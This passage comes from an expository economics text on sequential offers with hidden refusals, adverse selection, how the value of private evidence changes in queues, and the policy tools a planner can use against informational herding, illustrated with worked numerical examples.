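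No buyer is making a mistake. For a buyer with a good signal, the probability of High quality is 0.8 if she is first, 0.5 if she is second and only 0.2 if she is third. She would refuse if she knew that she was third or later, but she has to average over the positions she might hold. In a market of ten, a buyer with an offer and a good signal has a 53 per cent chance of being first, 17 per cent of being second and 30 per cent of being further back. Averaged over these positions, her probability of High quality is 0.53, so she expects to gain about 0.23 by accepting.

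If one of the ten buyers decided to refuse every offer, the market would work as if it had nine buyers, and total surplus would rise from 0.216 to 0.220. She would lose her expected gain of about 0.022, measured before the seller sets out, while the other nine would together gain about 0.026. No buyer therefore has a reason to do this.

Akkar cites the British bank HBOS as a possible real example. Regulators partly attributed its collapse to adverse selection, since many of its borrowers came to it after better-established banks had turned them away.

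Akkar also considers a version without the fixed price, in which each buyer names a price and the seller can refuse it in the hope of a better one. A buyer who thinks well of the object might then offer more than *c*, but any total surplus that is possible in this version is also possible in an equilibrium where nobody does. The seller deals with one buyer at a time, so a buyer needs to offer only as much as the seller expects to get by moving on. If later buyers will pay no more than *c*, the current buyer has no reason to pay more either.

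### When more buyers help

Akkar's first theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible signals and that buyers are in the most selective equilibrium. If one of the signals proves that quality is High, total surplus eventually rises with each additional buyer and approaches its full-information level, the prior multiplied by 1 − *c*. If no signal does, adding buyers eventually lowers surplus to its no-information level, which is the prior minus *c*, or zero if that is negative. In the example above, these levels are 0.35 and 0.20.

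The limiting beliefs in the table explain the decline. In a very large market, an offer lowers a buyer's probability of High quality to 0.20, and a good signal only brings it back to the prior of 0.50. Accepting at the prior is profitable when the cost is 0.3, so she accepts. With enough buyers, at least one is almost certain to get a good signal, whatever the quality.

The outcome is different if accepting at the prior would lose money. With a cost of 0.6, Akkar's formula gives a surplus of 0.10 for one buyer, 0.084 for two and 0.023 for four. With five or more, buyers would lose on average if they accepted after every good signal, so they accept after only some of them, just often enough that accepting breaks even. The object may still sell, and 60 per cent of those sold are of High quality, but total surplus is zero. If refusals were visible, the second buyer would always refuse and surplus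 would stay at 0.10.

Now suppose a good signal proves High quality. It appears with probability 0.75 if quality is High and never if quality is Low, and the cost is again 0.3. Nobody buys a Low-quality object, and each additional buyer is another chance to sell a High-quality one. Surplus is 0.26 with one buyer, 0.33 with two and almost exactly 0.35 with ten.

The restriction to the most selective equilibrium matters because, at a cost of 0.2, these signals also allow an equilibrium in which everyone accepts everything. Surplus is then 0.30 for any number of buyers, and the chance of seeing proof adds nothing to it.

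The theorem also doesn't specify how many buyers are enough. Suppose each buyer has only a one in a thousand chance of seeing proof when quality is High, and otherwise gets an ordinary signal of accuracy 0.8. At a cost of 0.3, surplus rises and falls much as in the table, then stays near 0.20 until the market has about 9,300 buyers. At that size, an equilibrium appears in which everyone buys only after seeing proof, with a surplus of almost 0.35. If the others follow this rule, about nine of them would see proof that a High-quality object is High and buy it, so being offered the object strongly suggests that quality is Low, and an ordinary good signal is no longer enough to justify buying. But the equilibrium in which buyers act on ordinary good signals also exists, however large the market becomes.

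### Proof and near-proof

Akkar summarises his condition as likelihood ratios that are unbounded from above. When there are finitely many signals, one of them must then prove High quality. Signals that only come arbitrarily close to proof are not always enough.

This example uses the unbounded signals from earlier, in which private beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1, with an even prior and a cost of one half. As the market grows, buyers require stronger signals before they buy, and a High-quality object becomes almost certain to sell. A buyer with the weakest signal that justifies buying is at the break-even point, where the odds of High quality are 1. In a large market, the signals that lead to a purchase are on average about twice as strong as this weakest one, so the odds that a sold object is of High quality are about 2. Since nearly all High-quality objects sell, about half of the Low-quality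 ones sell too.

Total surplus in this example is 0.125 with one buyer and rises to about 0.145 with four. As more buyers are added, it falls back towards 0.125, which is halfway between the no-information level of zero and the full-information level of 0.25.

The strength of bad news has much less influence on the limit. Complete learning in the standard sequence requires unbounded signals in both directions, but in a sequential offer even conclusive bad news may not prevent a Low-quality purchase. Suppose buyers always get a good signal if quality is High and get one with probability 0.2 if it is Low, so a bad signal proves Low quality. At a cost of 0.3, surplus is 0.32 with one buyer and 0.296 with two, and it approaches 0.20 as the number of buyers grows. It falls because each additional buyer might get a misleading good signal without knowing that someone else has proof of Low quality.

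Akkar notes that when an object has the same value to everyone and there are two possible quality levels, the winning bid in a large auction reveals the quality under the same condition on signals. This result goes back to Wilson and Milgrom in the 1970s. When the condition fails, the winning bid may still be close to the true value, whereas total surplus in Akkar's market falls to its no-information level. The bad news also differs, because the winner of an auction learns that her signal was the best of all, while a buyer in Akkar's market learns only that the buyers before her refused.

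### When people know how much time has passed

Time can be a clue to hidden refusals. *Biased Social Learning* (Herrera and Hörner, 2013) studies people who arrive at random times and decide at once whether to invest. Each person knows the time and sees all earlier investments, but doesn't see who arrived and declined. Someone who finds nobody waiting at a supposed taxi rank has a similar problem, because taxis may come so often that no queue forms, or the place may not be a taxi rank.

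When everyone can invest, as in the standard sequence, hiding refusals does not change the condition for complete learning. If signals are unbounded and quality is Low, investments eventually stop, and people become more pessimistic the longer they see none. They can interpret the lack of investments because they know how often people arrive on average, and because refusing is the only action they cannot see. Herrera and Hörner contrast this with a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people know only the total number who have acted. In that model, cascades can form only on the visible action.

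Herrera and Hörner also analysed a version that ends with the first investment, which makes it a sequential offer. Someone eventually accepts a High-quality object with probability one if good news is unbounded, but not if it is bounded. Early arrivals know that few people can have refused before them, so they are more willing to accept than later arrivals.

For the evenly distributed private beliefs above, their formulas give a surplus of about 0.152 in an endless queue. It is about 0.159 if people can see every refusal, and 0.125 in Akkar's market, where they have no information about their position. In this example, knowing the time therefore recovers most of the surplus lost when refusals are hidden.

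Hiding refusals can raise or lower surplus. Herrera and Hörner showed that, with bounded signals, the effect depends on how the strength of the weakest signal a person would accept compares with the average strength of all the signals she would accept, a comparison they call the *hazard ratio*. If the two strengths become more similar as people grow more demanding, hidden refusals lead to more acceptances of both High and Low quality, and to lower surplus. If they become less similar, the effects are reversed.

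More acceptances reduce surplus in the first case because the extra objects accepted are bad on average. They come from the group that nobody would otherwise take. Whether or not refusals are visible, the public belief about an object that nobody takes falls to the same point, where even the best possible signal would only just justify accepting it.

In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, a signal can multiply the odds of High quality by about 0.37 to 2.7. With an even prior and a cost of one half, an endless queue leaves 14 per cent of High-quality objects and 39 per cent of Low-quality ones untaken if refusals are hidden. These figures rise to 16 and 44 per cent if refusals are visible. Surplus is about 0.061 with hidden refusals and 0.070 with visible ones. A single person would also achieve 0.061, so the rest of the queue adds nothing when refusals are hidden.

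### When buyers name their own prices

Hidden refusals can also prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Zhu (2012), in *Finding a Good Price in Opaque Over-the-Counter Markets*, modelled financial markets in which a seller asks dealers for prices one at a time and the dealers do not know who has already been contacted. In the part of the model closest to Akkar's, the seller knows the asset's value, the dealers have only noisy signals of it, and a sale is efficient whether the value is high or low.

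In a working version of the paper, Zhu showed that a dealer's estimate of the asset's value falls when the seller contacts him, and falls further if there are more dealers. Unless signals are perfect, dealers in a large enough market disregard good signals, however precise, and quote low prices. The owner of a valuable asset may then refuse to sell, and trade can break down. In Akkar's example, the harm comes instead from selling Low-quality objects that should have stayed unsold. Both models suggest that a market can work better with fewer potential buyers.

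In Zhu's model, sellers can also return to a dealer whose price they refused. A seller who comes back reveals that the other dealers offered nothing better, so the dealer lowers his price.

Lauermann and Wolinsky (2016), in *Search With Adverse Selection*, asked whether the price in such a market reveals the object's value. In their model, the party who searches pays a small cost for each new contact. A low search cost allows a long search, so it plays much the same role as a large number of bidders in an auction. They found that prices can remain uninformative even when the search cost is very low, and traced this to a strong form of the winner's curse. According to Akkar's summary, the price in a large market typically reveals either everything or nothing about the value. Unbounded signals alone do not guarantee that it reveals everything.

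### When buyers pay for evidence

Akkar's buyers receive their signals for free, but a venture capitalist has to spend time and money investigating a start-up. *Chunky Information and Adverse Selection* (Cavounidis, 2022) considers appraisers who meet a prospect in random order, do not know their place in that order, and can buy evidence before they decide. The number of appraisers who can make a profit depends on whether evidence comes in arbitrarily small amounts.

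If it does, every appraiser expects a profit, however many there are. An appraiser stops investigating and refuses as soon as her belief falls to the point where more evidence is no longer worth its cost. Suppose she stops at a probability of 0.2 and the prior is 0.5. An extra appraiser would hold a belief of 0.2 if she knew others had refused the prospect, and 0.5 if she knew she was first. If she thinks she has a one in ten chance of being first, her belief is 0.23, so a little evidence is worth buying. The same reasoning applies to any number of appraisers, because she always has some chance of being first.

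If each piece of evidence has a minimum cost, only a limited number of appraisers can profit. A single piece may then push an appraiser's belief well below the point at which she would stop, so the prospects she refuses are worse than they would be without the minimum. An extra appraiser may therefore find an offer too discouraging to justify any investigation. In one of Cavounidis's examples, five active appraisers are enough to keep out a sixth.

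Cavounidis proves the limit by supposing that ever more appraisers made a profit. If some prospects were still rejected by all of them, the total cost of investigating those prospects would eventually exceed any possible gain. If almost every prospect were accepted by someone, accepted prospects would be no better on average than the prior implies, and some appraiser would do better by investigating further before accepting. The argument relies on that appraiser being able to buy more evidence whenever she wants.

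### When people care about the joint outcome

In the veto model by Chen, Ekmekci and Lauermann, a large number of voters who share an interest in blocking a bad reform achieve the full-information outcome. According to Akkar, this is partly because the organiser who approaches them knows whether the reform is bad and pays for each contact. She has reason to keep searching when the voters would want a veto and to give up when they would not.

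Shared interests alone would achieve less in the example with ten buyers and a cost of 0.3. If the buyers cared about total surplus, the best rule they could all follow would be to accept about a third of the time after a good signal. Surplus would then be 0.26 instead of 0.216, well short of 0.35. In the veto model, the organiser's decision to continue or stop helps close the remaining gap. Akkar's seller pays nothing for each visit, so he keeps going until someone accepts or nobody is left.

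## Whether better private evidence makes everyone better off

A person who decides alone cannot lose, on average, from better evidence. One source of signals is *Blackwell more informative* than another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. Blackwell proved in 1953 that this holds exactly when every person expects at least as high a payoff from the first source, whatever decision she faces. One direction follows because a person with the first source could add the noise herself and act as she would have with the second. If each source has two signals, the more informative source's good and bad signals are each at least as strong as the other source's.

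In a queue, a person's evidence consists of her own signal and the actions of those before her. If everyone's signals improve, she can still add noise to her own to recreate the old one, but she cannot make her predecessors do the same. They may now act differently, and she may learn less from their actions. Blackwell's theorem still applies to her combined evidence, but that evidence doesn't always improve when each private signal does.

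### A better-informed first mover

In the simplest case, only one person's signal improves. In the binary model with an even prior, a cost of one half and signals of accuracy 0.7, people far back in the queue are right with probability 0.753. Suppose the first person's signal instead has accuracy 0.701. If the second person's signal disagrees with her choice, he copies her because her choice is slightly stronger evidence. Everyone after him copies her too, so each person is right with probability 0.701.

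The first two people's chances of choosing correctly each rise by 0.001, while everyone after them becomes more likely to choose wrongly. Among a hundred people, the expected number of wrong choices rises from about 25 to 30. People far back in the queue would benefit from the first person's better signal only if its accuracy exceeded 0.753.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a person a *fashion leader* and note that a public report of the same accuracy, released before anyone acts, would have the same effect. Under their general *principle of countervailing adjustment*, people with better information from others tend to disregard their own signals sooner, which offsets part of the benefit.

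The harm depends on the better-informed person's position. If she goes second, she follows her own signal even when it conflicts with the first person's choice, because hers is slightly stronger. The first two actions then reveal two signals instead of one, and later accuracy rises to about 0.81. Some courts have used a similar order. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts still do something like this.

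### When everyone's evidence improves

Better evidence can also hurt when everyone receives it. Suppose each person has a test that is positive half the time if quality is High and never if it is Low. High and Low are equally likely at the outset, and accepting costs one half. A positive test proves that quality is High, so anyone who gets one accepts. People without a positive test accept only if someone before them has accepted. Nobody accepts a Low-quality object, and each new person has another chance of finding proof that quality is High.

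Now suppose everyone whose first test is negative takes a second test, which is favourable with probability 0.5 if quality is High and 0.2 if it is Low. A negative first test lowers the odds of High to 1/2, and a favourable second test raises them to 1.25, so the first person accepts. The second test makes her choice more accurate, but her acceptance no longer proves that quality is High. It raises the public odds only to 3.75. Two unfavourable results would still leave the second person with odds of 1.17, so he accepts whatever his test results, and so does everyone after him.

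| Position | Probability of a right choice with one test | With both tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Second | 0.875 | 0.838 |
| Third | 0.938 | 0.869 |
| Tenth | 1.000 | 0.900 |

Only the first person benefits from the second test. It also prevents complete learning, because the first person accepts a fifth of Low-quality objects and nobody later corrects her. If people could see each other's test results, everyone would do at least as well with both tests as with one.

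Sato and Shimizu defined an order that rules out such cases. One source is *more socially valuable* than another if it gives everyone in a standard sequence at least as high an expected payoff, whatever decision they face. The first person has no predecessors, so a more socially valuable source must also be Blackwell more informative. They also gave a counterexample to the converse.

They also proved that only unbounded sources can meet this standard. With bounded sources, people can stop learning before they are certain, and where they stop depends on the available choices. Better evidence may make people confident enough to stop sooner.

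For example, suppose investors decide in turn whether to bet on High or Low quality, and each can take a small or a large position. A small position gains 1 if the investor is right and loses 1 if she is wrong, while a large one gains 2 or loses 3.4. She therefore prefers the large position when the odds that she is right exceed 2.4. A single signal gives odds of 2.33 if its accuracy is 0.70 and 2.45 if its accuracy is 0.71.

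With accuracy 0.71, a cascade starts once one direction leads by two signals, because the next investor then takes a large position even if her own signal disagrees. With accuracy 0.70, a conflicting signal at that lead would make her take a small position, so her action still reveals her signal, and a cascade starts only at a lead of three. Investors far back in the queue are therefore right about 86 per cent of the time with accuracy 0.71 and 93 per cent with accuracy 0.70. Raising accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71 increases the first investor's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.43 but lowers that of late investors from 1.61 to 1.23.

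A source that is Blackwell more informative than another may not be more socially valuable, even if it is unbounded. In the example with two tests, suppose each person also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing complete proof of quality, with or without the second test. Both sources would then be unbounded, but the second test would still make the second person worse off.

Sato and Shimizu also give conditions that guarantee a gain for everyone. To see how this can happen, suppose a source proves the quality 40 per cent of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Someone who follows the proof when she has it and tosses a coin when she doesn't would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the source is Blackwell more informative than a signal of accuracy 0.7. With this source, each person does as well as if she could see all earlier signals. That is at least as good as seeing all earlier signals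 of accuracy 0.7, which is at least as good as seeing only the actions of the people who received them.

The gain remains if people without proof also receive some weaker evidence. Each person could ignore the weaker evidence, act on proof if she has it and otherwise copy the person before her. This would give her at least the payoff she would get from the proof-or-nothing source. A source better than the proof-or-nothing source is therefore more socially valuable than a signal of accuracy 0.7.

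In *Value of History in Social Learning*, Sato and Shimizu measured how much a person gains from seeing earlier actions in addition to her own signal. They found that the gain is highest when each signal gives either full information or none.

Ranking sources by limit payoff alone is much less demanding, and it places every unbounded source at least as high as any other. A planner cannot use this ranking to determine whether a particular improvement will help the first hundred people.

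### Two signals and two actions

Sato and Shimizu proved an important exception. If everyone in a standard sequence has a source with two signals and chooses between two actions, a Blackwell improvement makes no one worse off, except possibly in special cases where people can be exactly indifferent. Someone who responds to her signal takes one action after a good signal and the other after a bad one, so her action reveals her signal. Better evidence therefore cannot make such an action harder to interpret, as the second test did. It may start a cascade sooner, but by the theorem the resulting loss never outweighs the gain outside those special cases.

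Suppose accepting costs one half and the prior probability that accepting is right is 0.51. A cascade of acceptances starts when good signals lead by one, and a cascade of refusals starts when bad signals lead by two. Raising signal accuracy from 0.70 to 0.71 makes any given history of choices more reliable without changing the leads at which people stop learning. The probability that late decision makers choose correctly rises from about 0.756 to 0.767.

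When the prior is exactly even, the effect of a better signal depends on what indifferent people do. Suppose they follow their own signals. If signals have accuracy 0.7, people late in the queue then have an accuracy of 0.845. If the good signal becomes very slightly stronger and the bad signal's strength stays the same, a bad signal no longer quite cancels a good one. The second person therefore accepts after one acceptance even if his own signal is bad, and a cascade begins. Late accuracy falls to 0.753. If indifferent people toss a coin instead, late accuracy is already 0.753 before the change, so there is no such fall.

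The example of the better-informed first mover doesn't contradict the theorem, because only her signal improves. Nor does the investor example, because the investors have more than two actions.

### Stronger bad news when refusals are hidden

When an offer goes to one person after another and earlier refusals are hidden, better private evidence can reduce total surplus, even with only two signals and two actions. Akkar proved that surplus rises as good news becomes stronger but eventually falls as bad news becomes stronger. Both results hold in the most selective and the least selective equilibrium.

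In an example with three buyers, the prior is 0.5, the cost is 0.3 and the signals have accuracy 0.8, so their likelihood ratios are 4 and 1/4. The table shows what happens if either signal becomes conclusive while the other keeps its likelihood ratio.

| Signals | High-quality object sells | Low-quality object sells | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.8 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.274 |
| Bad signal proves Low quality | 100% | 57.8% | 0.263 |
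| Good signal proves High quality | 98.4% | 0% | 0.345 |

Making a bad signal proof of Low quality leads to more Low-quality sales because it also makes good signals more common for Low-quality objects. If only Low-quality objects produce bad signals, every High-quality object must produce a good one. For a good signal to keep a likelihood ratio of 4, a quarter of Low-quality objects must then produce one too, up from a fifth. Giving buyers with a bad signal a second look is one way to produce this change. The second look reverses every bad signal about a High-quality object, but also one in sixteen of the bad signals about Low-quality objects.

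That second look would raise a single buyer's surplus from 0.25 to 0.3125. With three buyers, however, a High-quality object goes unsold only 0.8 per cent of the time without it. Making those few extra sales adds about 0.003 to total surplus, but the second look also raises the chance of selling a Low-quality object by nine percentage points, which reduces total surplus by about 0.014.

When good news becomes stronger instead, the extra information goes to buyers who would otherwise have accepted. Some of them now refuse, which loses a few High-quality sales and prevents all the Low-quality ones.

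A stronger bad signal can raise surplus. When the signal is very weak, with a likelihood ratio above about 0.62, the three buyers accept whatever they see, and surplus is 0.20. Once the signal is strong enough to make them refuse, surplus jumps to about 0.247. Surplus then rises to 0.275 as the ratio falls to 0.33, and declines to 0.263 as the signal approaches proof.

The turning point comes when a buyer with a good signal would just be willing to accept if she knew that both others had received bad ones. Akkar says that adverse selection is *irrelevant* when she would accept even then. With *n* buyers, the condition is

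prior odds × (likelihood ratio of bad signal)ⁿ⁻¹ × likelihood ratio of good signal ≥ *c*/(1 − *c*).

In this example, the condition holds for two buyers until the bad signal's likelihood ratio falls below 0.11. The threshold is 0.33 for three buyers and 0.78 for ten, so stronger bad news becomes harmful sooner in larger markets.

The difference from the standard sequence arises both because a sequential offer ends with the first acceptance and because buyers cannot see earlier refusals. If the three buyers could see them, making the bad signal proof of Low quality would raise surplus from 0.282 to 0.3125, because one refusal would prove that the object was Low quality and no later buyer would buy it. When refusals are hidden, one buyer may have this proof while the next acts on a misleading good signal.

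Akkar extends the result to any finite number of signals by splitting one signal at a time into a better one and a worse one. Any Blackwell improvement of a finite source is a series of such splits. If buyers accepted at the original signal, splitting it never lowers surplus. If they refused, splitting it never raises surplus unless adverse selection is irrelevant at the better of the two new signals.

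Akkar borrows his names for these changes from lending, where staff may revise an algorithm's credit score. A *negative override* turns an acceptance into a refusal, and a *positive override* does the opposite. European Central Bank guidance from 2024 tells lenders to be more restrictive with positive overrides. Regulators usually justify such limits because they doubt lenders' ability to assess borrowers. In Akkar's model, positive overrides can reduce surplus even if every lender interprets the evidence correctly.

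### Withholding evidence from buyers

If extra evidence can reduce surplus, a regulator may be able to raise surplus by withholding some evidence. Akkar considers a regulator who can make buyers' signals less informative, for example by banning the use of certain data. The best policy, where one exists, reduces each buyer's evidence to a recommendation to accept or refuse. The recommendation is to accept only when the evidence is above some threshold, and buyers must find the recommendation worth following.

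If buyers always obeyed, the regulator would recommend accepting only when the buyer's evidence justified it even if everyone else had refused. The regulator therefore plans for the largest possible number of earlier refusals, while a buyer deciding for herself considers the average number. Akkar proved that buyers follow these recommendations whenever the cost is at least as high as the prior. At lower costs, the best policy may be different because buyers must be willing to follow it.

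In the earlier example with ten buyers and a cost of 0.3, the best policy recommends accepting after only about a third of good signals, chosen at random. Buyers would follow the same rule if they cared about total surplus, and it raises surplus to 0.26. A buyer told to refuse obeys because her probability of High quality is then about 0.27, just below the cost. With three buyers, the regulator would suppress about 8 per cent of good signals, and surplus would rise by only 0.001.

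The policy is risky because Akkar's result assumes that buyers settle on the most selective equilibrium, and less informative signals can create new equilibria with lower surplus. With ten buyers, a recommendation to refuse is such weak evidence that a buyer who was sure to be first would accept anyway. So there is also an equilibrium in which everyone accepts regardless of the recommendation, and surplus is 0.20, less than without the policy. This equilibrium does not exist with the original signals, because a buyer with an ordinary bad signal would refuse even if she were first.

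### Adding noise to a standard sequence

Noise can help in a standard sequence for a different reason, by making people's actions reveal more. In the binary model with accuracy 0.7, suppose the first person's accuracy is reduced to 0.699. The second person then follows her own signal even when it conflicts with his choice. If the first two people choose differently, the third person's accuracy is reduced by slightly more than the first's was, and so on for the first member of each later pair. A cascade now starts only after both members of a pair have acted on their own signals and agreed.

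In this example, a tiny amount of noise raises the accuracy of people late in the queue from 0.753 to almost 0.845. It helps even a short queue, because the third person's chance of being right rises from 0.742 to about 0.784, while the first person's falls by only 0.001.

In *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers found the highest long-run accuracy that a regulator can achieve by adding noise, assuming that people know how much noise there is and that the prior is even. A cutoff divides the signals into an upper and a lower group. If *R* is the largest value, across all cutoffs, of the upper group's likelihood ratio divided by the lower group's, the regulator can reach an accuracy of *R*/(1 + *R*) or get as close to it as desired. With binary signals of accuracy 0.7, *R* is (7/3)/(3/7), or 5.44, which gives 0.845.

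The general method uses many very noisy signals to move the public belief gradually until it is almost strong enough to start a cascade. The next person receives a much more informative signal. If that signal agrees with the public belief, the belief jumps well into the cascade region; otherwise, it returns close to even odds and the process starts again. A cascade therefore forms only after a large jump, when the public belief is as accurate as the regulator can make it.

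Arieli and colleagues proved that a regulator who wants people to choose correctly can do no better in the long run by watching their actions and adjusting the noise than by fixing the whole noise schedule in advance. A promoter who wants people to choose a particular action, however, can gain by watching. With signals of accuracy 0.7 and a 40 per cent prior probability of High quality, their formula implies that the promoter could make people settle on acceptance almost 71 per cent of the time.

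How much noise helps depends on the signals. It cannot improve long-run accuracy when private beliefs are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, because a queue with those signals already reaches the limit of two thirds. It also cannot help in the long run when signals are unbounded in both directions, because accuracy already approaches 1. The largest gains occur when signals are unbounded in only one direction. Arieli and colleagues constructed examples in which an ordinary queue does barely better than chance, but added noise could bring its long-run accuracy arbitrarily close to 1.

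In these examples, good news can be arbitrarily strong, but bad news is always very weak. One acceptance on mildly good news can be enough to make nearly everyone accept, because hardly any bad signal can outweigh it. Suppose people instead learn only whether they have very strong good news, with a likelihood ratio of 100. Everyone refuses until someone receives it, and each refusal slightly lowers the public odds of High quality. Once those odds fall below 1 to 100, people refuse even if they receive such news. If very strong news is rare, the queue settles on the wrong action for about 1 per cent of High-quality objects and 5 per cent of Low-quality ones.

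This arrangement may take a very long time to work, because people must wait for rare evidence. The formula measures only accuracy in the limit, and people who receive noisier signals before then may make worse choices. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether a regulator could also use noise to make people learn faster.

Differences between people can act as noise without any regulator. *Social diversity for reducing the impact of information cascades on social learning* (2018) models a diverse population whose choices are harder for others to interpret. This reduces the pressure to conform, so enough diversity can prevent cascades and improve decisions far back in the queue. But the first people do worse, so a small group may lose overall.

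## What a planner can and cannot repair

People in a standard sequence start copying too early because nobody considers what her choice could teach those behind her. A planner who cares about the whole queue would consider it. How much she would change depends on how many people are still to come and on whether she can give people orders or can only choose what they see and what they earn.

### A first group that decides alone

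The simplest remedy is to stop some early decision makers from seeing each other's choices, so that each has to act on her own signal. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied such a group and called its members guinea pigs. In the 2000 working version, he also took the viewpoint of a firm selling a product and explained promotions as attempts to overcome herding.

Take twenty people in the binary model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, with signals of accuracy 0.7. The first M people, an odd number, decide alone. The other 20 − M see those choices and copy the majority. None of them could do better by using her own signal, because a contrary signal can at most bring her to even odds. If *Q* is the probability that the majority of the M is right, the expected number of right choices is

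0.7 × M + *Q* × (20 − M).

The best *M* is 7. *Q* is then 0.874, and about 16.3 of the twenty people choose correctly on average, compared with about 14.9 if they are left to themselves and toss a coin when indifferent. The first two people lose nothing, since each would have been right with probability 0.7 anyway. The next five together make about 0.24 fewer correct choices, and the last thirteen make about 1.57 more.

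The best size of the group grows with the length of the queue, though much more slowly.

| People in the queue | Best size of first group | Expected right choices with the group | Expected right choices without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 7 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 19 | 91.7 | 75.2 |
| 1,000 | 43 | 984.3 | 753.0 |

In long queues, the best size for the first group grows by roughly two dozen people with each tenfold increase in N. A planner who misjudges N can do harm. A first group of 19 is best for a queue of a hundred people, but in a queue of twenty, only 14.3 people would then choose correctly, fewer than with no planner.

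Much of the gain in the table comes from replacing coin tosses. If indifferent people follow their own signals instead, 16.4 of the twenty choose correctly without the planner's help. The best first group then has five members and raises that number only to about 16.9, if everyone after the group decides for herself.

### What a planner would order

If the size of the first group is fixed in advance, some of its members decide alone when they could have used the evidence from earlier choices. In a group of seven, once the first four people agree, the other three cannot change the majority, yet they still have to decide alone. A planner who watches the choices and can tell each person how to use her signal would stop making people decide alone as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

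For the twenty people above, the planner does best by telling each person to follow her own signal until one side leads by three signals, and then telling everyone left to choose that side. Once only five people remain, a lead of two is enough. This rule produces about 17.1 right choices on average, the most any rule can achieve if people reveal their signals only through their actions.

At a lead of two, a person who follows her own signal instead of copying lowers her probability of being right from 0.845 to 0.70. This loss is worthwhile only if at least five people behind her can use what she reveals. Each further signal in the lead cuts the odds of a wrong herd by more than half, so the lead a planner requires grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

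Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, solved the planner's problem for an endless queue with general signals. Their planner sees actions but not signals, and weights each person's payoff by δ times the weight on the previous person's. The more weight she gives to later people, the stronger the public evidence must be before she lets people herd. But if signals are bounded, she still lets them herd eventually, possibly on the wrong action.

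In the binary example, a planner settles for a lead of two if δ is below about 0.81, requires three if δ is between about 0.81 and 0.94, and requires at least four above that. At δ = 0.9, she accepts a 0.07 probability of a wrong herd. *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* (Smith and Sørensen, 1997), an earlier draft, had already found that wrong herds still occur when people take their successors into account. This happens because one more signal rarely changes what later people do once the public belief is nearly certain, but following it still lowers the expected payoff of the person who has it.

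A chapter of Tian's *Essays in Informational Economics* (2016), written with the same two co-authors, gives a fuller version of the argument. It shows that the chance of a wrong herd goes to zero as δ approaches 1, and that selfishness is not the only cause of herding, since even a planner has to pass information through a small set of actions. For example, if people had a third option that was always slightly worse than accepting, the planner would sometimes want them to choose it to express a weaker opinion.

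Tian also compares the planner's rule with the independent first group, a remedy Banerjee proposed in 1992. The planner could use such a group, but it is never her best option, because her rule responds to earlier choices. In the example with twenty people, this flexibility raises the expected number of right choices by about 0.8.

### Leaning against the popular action

With richer signals, a planner can move the point at which a person switches from one action to the other, rather than only choosing whether people use their signals fully or ignore them. Smith and colleagues showed that she moves it against the crowd, which they call *contrarian* behaviour. The more the public belief favours High quality, the more confident a person must be before the planner wants them to accept. The result requires the log-concavity condition that also rules out cascades starting partway through a queue.

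Tian gives an example with two people, a professor and a student. Private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accepting is right if quality is High, and the student sees what the professor does but not why. The professor cares only about the student. Suppose the public belief in High quality is 0.8. A selfish professor would accept whenever his probability of High, after combining the public belief with his private one, was above one half. This professor accepts only when it is above two thirds. He therefore refuses 20 per cent of the time instead of about 10, and the student learns something substantial from either action.

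The student would be right with probability 0.840 when deciding alone, 0.868 after watching a selfish professor and 0.872 after watching the unselfish one. Being unselfish lowers the professor's own chance of being right from 0.840 to 0.822. He loses about five times as much as the student gains, so leaning this far is worthwhile only when many people benefit from it. A planner who counted the two equally would ask him to lean much less.

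### Paying people instead of ordering them

A planner usually cannot order people to use signals she cannot see, but she can change their payoffs. To make a selfish person more reluctant to accept, she can tax acceptances or subsidise refusals.

Smith and colleagues proposed payments that also depend on what the next person does. An acceptance raises the public belief, which helps later people if quality is High and misleads them if it is Low. The planner would like to reward the first effect and penalise the second, but she does not know the quality. The next person's choice gives her evidence about it, because that person has their own signal. The planner can set one payment for an acceptance that the next person copies and another for one that the next person doesn't, so that the expected reward matches the effect on later people whether quality is High or Low.

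With two actions, people receive a higher payment if the next person copies them. Tian compares this to how academia rewards authors for citations. The scheme needs adjusting when an action would start a cascade, because the next person's choice then gives no information about quality.

A planner could also pay to change how precise some people's private signals are, as in the model of Arghal, He and colleagues (2025). They also consider a biased planner who wants people to take a particular action, and the same tools can then derail learning.

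### Why disclosure and a finite budget are not enough

With evenly distributed private beliefs, learning is inefficient, meaning the expected total number of errors is infinite. Rosenberg and Vieille left open whether hiding part of the history could make learning efficient. Brandl and colleagues answered the question in October 2026 for signals whose tails behave like a power *x*ᵅ.

The planner sees all the actions and decides what to tell each person. She may reveal everything, nothing, the last few actions or a random summary. She may also offer each person a subsidy for one of the two actions. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Every subsidy is below 1, because a subsidy of 1 would make a person take the subsidised action whatever they believed. The planner's *budget* is the expected total she offers, and her *expenditure* is the expected total she pays.

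When learning is inefficient without a planner, that is, when α is at least 1, a planner with a finite budget cannot make it efficient, whatever she discloses. To make it efficient, she must make offers arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

Disclosure fails because of the same conflict that slows learning without a planner. Precise information prevents mistakes but makes a person's action less revealing, and vague information does the opposite.

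The proof assumes that the expected number of errors is finite and derives a contradiction. A person's own signal can prevent only a limited share of the mistakes she would make without it. With evenly distributed beliefs, at least a quarter remain. If offers stay bounded away from 1, the expected change in the planner's log odds after each action is at most proportional to the chance that the person would have erred without her signal. The total expected change in the log odds would therefore be finite too. The planner then could not be sure of approaching certainty, and people would keep making mistakes, which contradicts the assumption.

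Subsidies have a similar problem. Suppose private beliefs are evenly distributed and the public odds of High quality are 99 to 1. Without a subsidy, a person refuses only if her private belief is below 0.01. If quality is Low, she refuses with probability 0.02, so a wrong herd takes a long time to break. A subsidy of 0.83 for refusing would raise her cutoff to 0.1 and her chance of refusing in this case to 0.19.

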